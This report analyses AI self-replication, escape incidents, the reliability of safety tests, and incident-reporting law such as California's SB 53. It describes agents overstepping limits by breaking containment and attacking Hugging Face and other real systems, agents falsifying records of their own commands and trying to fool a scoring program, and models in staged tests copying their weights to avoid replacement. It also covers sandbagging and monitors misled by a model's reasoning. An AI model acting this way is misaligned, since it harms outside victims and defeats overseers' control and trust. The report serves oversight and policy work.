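An AI copying itself should raise an immediate alarm when a copy is found on a machine whose owner never agreed to host it, and that copy has either made another working copy or come back after being removed. For a frontier model, the first unauthorised copy is enough, because the weights have already leaked. The size of the response should depend on the model. The people who deal with ordinary computer worms should handle a slow model running on TV boxes, but a model with Astra's hacking skills would be a national emergency.

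Investigators can work out later whether a person or the model started the copying. Zhou and Freeman expect a small replicator to double in days. If it doubled every three days, a week's delay would leave about five times as many copies to remove.

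## When does an attempted escape signal danger?

Before a model can run on a stranger's server, it has to get out of wherever its developer keeps it. News reports use the word "escape" for at least four kinds of event, which call for very different responses:

- A staged attempt. Researchers give a model a reason and an apparent opportunity for exfiltration, the copying of its weights out of the developer's control, and watch what it does.
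- A containment breach. An agent working on a task reaches systems or networks that its sandbox should have shut off.
- A breach of an outside system. The agent gets into computers that belong to somebody else.
- Actual exfiltration. The weights leave.

Only exfiltration of the weights can't be undone, since a developer can still switch off an escaped agent whose weights remain on the developer's machines. One incident can combine several of these events. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their containment and then into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's account of what they took lists credentials, code and data, but no weights.

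Researchers first studied staged attempts. In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gave several models a goal and let them find memos about a plan to replace them with a model that had a different goal. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus sometimes tried to copy what looked like their own weights over the replacement. The memos and servers were fake, so the tests showed that a model might attempt this under pressure, but not that it could get past real security. By April 2026, there was less doubt about models' ability to escape. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. It did, then went beyond the request by building itself a route to the wider internet.

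In both tests, a researcher had set up the escape. In the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed from July 2026 onward, nobody had.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in attacking software through known flaws. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent did most of what followed, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

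Some of the exercises were impossible because the flaw the agent had to use did not allow an attack. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they all got software from the same internal service, and on 8 July one of them began leaving messages there. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

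Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any exercise in the test, so early reports that they were after the answers were wrong. They expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about how that program worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without leaving the test environment.

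The agents divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some risked failing their own exercise to run experiments that could teach the group something useful. Others tried to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another, though only on a small scale.

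Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the agents and shut them out on its own. It had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised whose agents they were, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected any of its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own research network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials after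 the attack. That was nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI went public on 21 July, although California's AI law did not require it to report the incident.

### The alerts that came earlier

The agents had been behaving like this since May. During training that month, one agent that lacked a file left a note asking other agents to upload it, and such notes grew into an earlier message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the same software service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet use.

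On 27 June a security tool flagged agents probing the research network during an ExploitGym run. The staff on call found that the agents were using the software service as a message board and as a way into the network, but said there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. The next day, after another alert, staff found evidence that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the gaps it had found, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. A day later, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

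The alert of 27 June was a missed alarm. A company that stops one evaluation run loses some computing time and a few days' results, so by the C / L rule even a small chance of something worse was reason enough to stop the run. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

The response to the July alert was faster, but it still failed because OpenAI treated the problem as a set of security holes. It repaired them and then restarted the tests with agents that had just as much reason to look for new ones. The people in charge of incident response had not understood what the messages meant.

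### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and one from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt, to examine the agents' behaviour. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

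Wijk and colleagues mostly investigated the period from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the episodes during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's handling of the incident or its planned repairs. Their account of the missed alerts therefore relies on what OpenAI told them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say that, except where they note it, the redactions hid nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their drafting decisions.

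Nobody could read that much material in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios that the team doesn't believe this agent deceived them but can't confirm it (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*). The head counts are more certain, because OpenAI has accepted METR's figure for the attackers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The 7% figure for falsified records is less certain and may be too low, since more thorough forgeries would have been harder to spot.

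### Anthropic's break-ins and the visa forms

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins, and a later search found a fourth. In each case Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so the model did not have to get past any barrier to get out.

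- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs, recognised each time that the company was real, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public site. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
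- An unnamed research model could not reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. It stopped when it realised that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic at first judged the three incidents it knew about to be closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the history, were much more likely to recognise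 that the system was real.

Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had acted recklessly. It found no sign in any of the four cases that a model had hidden what it did, worked with other agents or pursued a goal beyond the exercise. Its tests before release had not revealed behaviour this serious. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cited the incidents and raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

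According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 had also taken actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a British government test that deliberately gave it internet access.

All of these models had instructions to hack something, but the model that applied for American visas did not. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that its job was to fill in a practice copy of a government form, and that when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that. It sent one application in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them and says that nobody compromised its systems.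 In July, another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and the company did not detect this until late September.

### Are newer models better behaved?

Anthropic's later tests suggest that they are. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, escaped from sandboxes less often in controlled tests.

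*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in a leaky sandbox, with something useful just outside. Recent Claude models still reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, though they then misbehaved far less often than earlier models. Simple measures, including explaining the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%. This is encouraging, and it suggests that many of these models reach outside partly because nobody has told them the rules.

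A lower rate doesn't guarantee fewer incidents. If the rate halves while companies run three times as many agents in similar conditions, the number of incidents goes up by half. A good score may also be partly due to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's review of Mythos 5.2 linked this recognition to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, but the company says little about how much the recognition changes behaviour.

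### A warning shot, or cheating on a test?

Cotra calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and doubts that the next one will be as easy to see. She notes that half a year earlier, the typical known case of cheating was a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. In July, hundreds of agents ran joint projects that outlasted any one of them. They focused on fooling a scoring program, but she thinks they could easily have focused on fooling people. She expects that by early 2027 agents will be able to keep a hidden operation going inside the company that built them. She calls relying on better sandboxes alone a "losing battle" because more capable agents with the same motives will find new holes.

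Others see a more ordinary explanation. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* argues that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's hacks would have happened without prompting. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and later drew the same conclusion about Anthropic's in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. On this view, OpenAI built agents that don't give up, removed their safeguards, told them to hack, gave some of them impossible tasks and left a way out.

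These facts explain why the agents attacked things, but not why they falsified records or why some sacrificed their own scores for the group. They also don't easily explain the visa applications, since that model had no instruction to hack and still went looking for a live system when the practice one failed. The exact wording of OpenAI's instructions would help settle how much the agents did on their own initiative, but Forlini reports that the company has not published it.

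The sceptics have a somewhat stronger case when it comes to motive, because the agents mainly wanted to pass the test. But Cotra also found that agents often wanted to help one another, or to make the whole group more capable, even when this didn't help with their own exercise. How reassuring their motives are depends on what we are trying to infer from them.

It makes no difference to the people under attack. Hugging Face had to stop an intruder without knowing who or what it was. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately carried out the same intrusion, we would probably call it dangerous cyber-espionage.

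Agents' motives help predict what they will do next. Agents that only want to pass a test have little reason to continue once it is over, and activity on the message board fell sharply after many of the runs ended on 12 July. An agent that wanted to keep running would treat the end of the test as an obstacle. Motive also determines which fix will work. Removing impossible exercises might help with agents that cheat when they are stuck, but not with agents that want to stay out of reach.

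But motive takes a long time to establish, and first impressions can be wrong. Anthropic needed about six weeks and a series of experiments to correct its reading of Mythos 5, and it now says it should not have relied so heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. A developer should therefore decide whether to stop the agents based on what they have done, and use evidence about motive to decide when to restart them and with what changes.

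### What makes an attempt more alarming

By May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents at four large developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including some sandbox escapes. No company can treat every such incident as an emergency. The break-ins that the companies have described in most detail differ in ways that help to grade their seriousness.

| Break-in | What people had asked for | Repeated? | Concealed? | Coordinated? | Who stopped it |
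|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hacking inside a sandbox | Yes; agents had broken out since May | Yes, from the scoring program | Yes, about 700 agents | Hugging Face |
| Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name | Hacking, with no stated limits | Yes, in four runs | No | No | Nobody; Anthropic found it in a review |
| Mythos 5 and the software package | Hacking, with no stated limits | One run, but often in simulated repeats | No | No | The public site, which removed the package |
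| The unnamed research model | Hacking, with no stated limits | One run | No | No | The model itself |

An escape attempt is more worrying the further it goes beyond what the model was asked to do. Mythos was told to escape in April, the Hugging Face agents were told to attack something else, and the visa model was only asked to fill in a form. The visa case did the least harm, but it is the best evidence that such behaviour could occur in ordinary office work. Hoefer explains that American federal guidance from October similarly counts an agent's significant uninstructed actions against its operator's controls as an incident, even if nobody outside is affected.

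Repetition shows that the behaviour is more than a fluke, but the rate depends on which runs one counts. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. When Anthropic recreated the situation that had tempted Mythos 5, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The higher figures are a better basis for planning, because agents will run into broken tasks and open connections again. Good behaviour also needs to be tested repeatedly, since the research model that stopped its attack of its own accord continued it in most of the reruns.

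Once a model has concealed something, all later reassuring evidence is less reliable, including clean test results and monitors that raise no alerts. This is true even if the concealment wasn't aimed at people, because a record altered to fool a scoring program will also mislead a human who reads it. A model can also mislead a monitor without trying to hide anything. One of Anthropic's new monitors, tested on the Mythos 5 transcript, missed the attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the whole thing was a simulation.

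When agents work together, what one learns can outlast it. On 19 July, a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the software service. Switching off the agents that cause an incident is therefore not enough if their notes and tools remain.

Whether an escape attempt succeeds should carry less weight than it usually does. A successful attempt shows that the safeguards failed, but a failed one shows just as much about what the agent was willing to do, and later attempts may succeed. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the software service. Other agents managed it within 18 days, partly by using information they had shared.

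If only an outsider stops an attack, the developer was not in control of its own test and can't know how many other attacks it has missed. Anthropic's cases were worse in one respect, because neither of the first two victims it reached had noticed anything. Anthropic found the break-ins only because it went looking after someone else's scandal.

The Hugging Face attack has nearly all of these features, and it warranted at least stopping every agent involved. But it was not a sign of imminent catastrophe in either sense, because the agents were mainly trying to pass a test, and OpenAI still held the weights and could shut the models down. It would have been such a sign if the agents had used their control of OpenAI's research systems to copy weights out, or had tried as hard to hide from the staff as they did from the scorer.

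## How far can the tests be trusted?

Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal how recklessly Mythos 5 could behave, and the company found out only by searching its old records. Tests can also overstate the danger, because a model that outscores virologists on written questions may be of little use to an amateur in a laboratory.

### How a test misses a danger

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, which includes writing good instructions, supplying tools and allowing enough time. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and asked them to choose the next experiment. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. But one-sentence hints showed that the agents had the knowledge they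 needed, so a user who knows enough to supply the hint could get much more out of them than the score alone indicates.

Those agents also had only one try at each task. An agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts on average has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 63% chance in a hundred. A criminal who can keep trying will therefore probably find an ability that the testers missed.

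A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models can sometimes do this when told to. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) notes that AISI had no evidence of models doing it unprompted. This is only mildly reassuring, because successful sandbagging would look like an ordinary low score.

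Finally, a test of one agent can't show what a group will do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared notes and divided up the work. OpenAI had intended to keep them apart, and would have seen neither behavior if it had succeeded. Astra's attack on a web browser used up to 64 subordinate agents. The number of agents is therefore a test setting, like the amount of computing power, and finding no dangerous behavior in a group of one size is little evidence about larger groups.

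### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is now so common that testers have to assume it. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended), according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote outright that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

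The 96% figure counts cases in which Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test, which it could do without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still behave as usual. Anthropic's own figure comes closer to measuring behaviour. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, awareness of a test shaped a choice. As cheema explains, this figure comes from tools that read the model's internal activity, and the share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. It doesn't show whether the choice was better or worse than the one the model would otherwise have made.

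Testers need a model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, a property cheema calls evaluation invariance. A model with this property is still a good test subject even if it recognises every test.

Without a measure of invariance, even the people who run the tests can't agree on what an improvement means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in their investigations of the British hacking test. But the two organisations disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because the models recognised the evaluation. The effects of improved training would probably carry over to ordinary use, but good behaviour that depends on recognising a test might not.

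Reading a model's written reasoning is one way to notice such thoughts. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

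### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

Suppose testers run a model 300 times and it never does anything dangerous. If it misbehaves at a true rate p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model shows the tested behavior in 1% of runs, the chance that 300 runs will all be clean is about 5%. So 300 clean runs let us rule out rates above roughly 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. In general, after n clean runs, the highest rate we can't rule out at that confidence is about 3/n.

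| Independent runs, all clean | Highest rate still possible (95% confidence) | Dangerous runs a day at that rate, if the model runs a million times a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be zero, but 300 runs can't show that. How much this matters depends on the behaviour. A developer can tolerate a model that occasionally deletes the wrong file, but not one that tries to copy out its own weights once a day.

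The shortcut also makes test results look more reassuring than they are, because it assumes that runs are independent, and real ones rarely are. If the 300 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the model's behaviour depends entirely on the scenario, the testers have only 30 independent observations. Nearly 10% of similar scenarios could still trigger the behaviour.

Evaluation awareness could undermine the results more. In a worst case, a model would behave perfectly whenever it considered that it might be under test, and it would consider this in 96% of runs. Only 12 of the 300 runs would then show how it behaves otherwise, and even if all 12 were clean, its rate of misbehaviour in such runs could still be as high as about 22%. Nobody has established that Mythos 5.2 is like this, but how far its results can be trusted depends heavily on how much evaluation awareness changes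 its behaviour.

Companies can examine far more runs by searching records of past ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search for break-ins missed a batch of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. After finding the fourth break-in there, the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged for possible signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

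Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but that is not the rate at which Claude misbehaves when it has the chance. Many of the transcripts had nothing to do with hacking, and all four incidents came from tests that a single outside partner had built. In Anthropic's reruns of its break-in, Mythos 5 was willing to do serious harm about 80% of the time. The overall rate is the product of two things:

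P(misbehaviour) = P(tempting situation) × P(misbehaviour in that situation)

Staged tests measure the second factor, while records of past runs reflect both. A company can quickly raise the first factor by connecting its agents to more systems, and its old records will then be a poor guide to future runs.

Running a test more times corrects errors due to chance, such as a lucky guess or a rare ability that didn't appear in a few attempts. It doesn't correct errors that recur in every run because the test is badly prompted, or because the model recognises it or deliberately fails it. Repeating such a test a thousand times gives the same wrong answer with more confidence. Correcting these errors requires a different test, with new questions, better tools, another team or conditions closer to real use.

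### How a test invents a danger

In July 2026, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt did no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 went outside the exercise in nine of the 43 runs (21%). That rate would be a bad estimate for ordinary use, because the testers had given the model a hacking goal, switched off the usual safeguards against hacking and deliberately left the internet connected. Anthropic notes that the open connection was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time but no longer is.

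In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation to check a common objection to such tests, that the model knew none of it was real. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, as long as we use a contrived test to learn what a model is willing to do and not how often it will do it.

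Leaked answers can make a model look more capable than it is. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few human participants came across questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on one benchmark early. A model can be trained on the same questions, and a high score may then reflect memory. Reilly and colleagues took their tasks from laboratory records that a model was unlikely to have seen on the open internet.

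Models can also cheat. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. In one hacking test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt was worth knowing about, but the test result could show little or nothing about the skill it was meant to measure, since a model could pass only by cheating.

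Even a genuine score on new questions may not predict how well a model does the real task. Everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, blurry images and conflicting results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks because benchmarks built on charts and images chosen for scientific papers may miss this ambiguity.

### Novices in a real laboratory

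Zhang and colleagues gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments a set of biology problems to solve at a computer. With AI, they were about four times as accurate as with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. The AI models often did even better working alone, so the novices were not getting the best answers the models could give.

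The results were very different in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, randomly divided into two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without their safety classifiers. Both groups worked on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

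Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 using only the internet (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the AI group got further, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group.

The trial is good evidence against a huge effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

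*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), found from participants' notebooks that only 29 people in the AI group had used a workable combination of materials and method in one task. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. In the earlier analysis, 56 people had appeared to have chosen the right materials, and their low success rate suggested that lack of practical skill was the main obstacle. The AI models had often given wrong advice, including several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

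This doesn't prove that better advice would have helped the others succeed, because the people who chose well may also have been more careful. But the trial probably understates what a novice could do with a current model, and it may also understate how much other users would benefit. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

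Trials can take so long that newer models come out before they finish. METR (2026) reports that one trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, during which companies launched four new frontier models. Recruiting is also slow. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a test of how much a pre-release model helps people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams.

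METR proposes running in-depth trials perhaps twice a year and using benchmarks for the models released in between. A developer might then run a model with inadequate safeguards for some months before a trial reveals the problem. METR accepts this risk only when the developer can tighten the safeguards afterwards, which rules out the approach for models that anyone can download.

### Which evidence should count most?

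The weight of a result depends on whether it points towards danger or away from it.

| Evidence | If it points to danger | If it points to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Weak: the model may know the answers but be little help with the real task | Strong if the questions are much easier than the real task and elicitation was good; otherwise weak |
| Expert red-teaming | Moderate: experts can tell whether the help is useful, but a novice might not be able to use it | Moderate: depends on the experts' skill and how long they tried |
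| Controlled trial | Strong: the comparison group shows what people can do without the model | Moderate: a small trial can miss a real effect, and newer models may help more |
| Incident in use | Strongest: the harm, or the attempt, really happened | Weak: incidents may go unnoticed, or the right conditions may not have arisen yet |

Benchmarks used to be most useful for ruling out danger, because a model that knew less than experts was unlikely to replace them. Now that models beat experts on most biology benchmarks, developers can rarely use one to show that a model is safe. METR suggests treating trials as "first among equals" while still considering the other evidence.

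A developer may have a new model with excellent benchmark scores and a year-old trial in which AI made little difference. The trial tested older models, and the new model's scores are a reason to expect it to help more than they did. This evidence justifies keeping strong safeguards in place while somebody runs another trial, but not declaring an emergency. An incident would be stronger evidence, but a developer that waits for one loses the chance to prevent it.

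## Which results and incidents must be reported by law?

California's SB 53 also mostly requires reports only after harm has occurred. A developer that loses control of a model, or has its weights stolen, usually doesn't have to report it to the state if nobody is hurt.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first law of its kind in the United States. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Two of its definitions determine what they must report.

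A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

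A "critical safety incident" is any of these four events:

- **Weights.** Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

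The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The developer makes that judgement itself. Both deadlines run from discovery, so they may never start for a company that monitors its models badly.

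The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a model with Astra's hacking skills, the theft wouldn't be a critical safety incident until somebody was injured, so until then the developer wouldn't have to report it at all. In SB 53, "imminent" refers only to physical harm that is close in time, not to a last chance that is about to pass. An imminent billion-dollar loss wouldn't shorten the deadline from 15 days to 24 hours.

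*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists changes made to the bill to meet opponents' concerns. One change limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. Another cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

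### What happens to a worrying test result

A test result alone, however alarming, is not a critical safety incident, so the incident rules didn't require OpenAI to announce in August that Astra might have reached Critical. SB 53 covers results through routine reporting instead. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

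A large developer can also be fined for breaking its own published safety framework, which gives companies' if-then commitments some legal force. But each company writes its own framework and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The law's whistleblower protection is broader than its reporting duty. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents may go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. An employee may therefore be free to warn the authorities about a test result that the company has no duty to report.

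According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the idea behind SB 53 is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks it. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later rules, but incident reports can't provide much of it if almost nothing qualifies as an incident.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), both laws shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of an incident as California. Officials will hear about the same few events sooner, but the theft of a model's weights will probably still go unreported if nobody is hurt.

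The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The definition covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. It is broader than California's, since it can apply when nobody is physically hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion. The developer first decides whether an event qualifies, but the AI Office can investigate if it is not satisfied.

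The Act's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, adds deadlines that depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Cybersecurity breaches include model weights leaving the developer's control, whether a person or the model copies them. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company's practices fit both SB 53 and this code.

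### Why California didn't count the Hugging Face attack

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three of the four kinds of incident clearly don't apply. No one has reported that the agents took any weights. OpenAI had lost control of them, but nobody died or was injured. The damage was far below the scale of a catastrophe.

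The deception clause comes much closer to applying than the others, because it is the only one that doesn't require harm. The agents falsified some records of their own actions and tried to fool OpenAI's scoring program. To make this reportable, somebody would have to show that the agents were deceiving OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring, that the behaviour demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, and that the exclusion for evaluations didn't apply.

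The law's exclusion for evaluations appears only in the deception clause, and it covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion probably did not apply. It still gave OpenAI an argument against the only clause that could have required a report.

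The requirement of a materially higher catastrophic risk was probably the bigger obstacle. People who see the attack as a major warning shot would say it met that requirement, while those who see it as a containment failure would disagree. Snow also gave his answer before late August, when outside investigators published their findings on the falsified records. On the evidence now available, a report under the deception clause would be defensible, though I wouldn't expect a company to offer that interpretation voluntarily.

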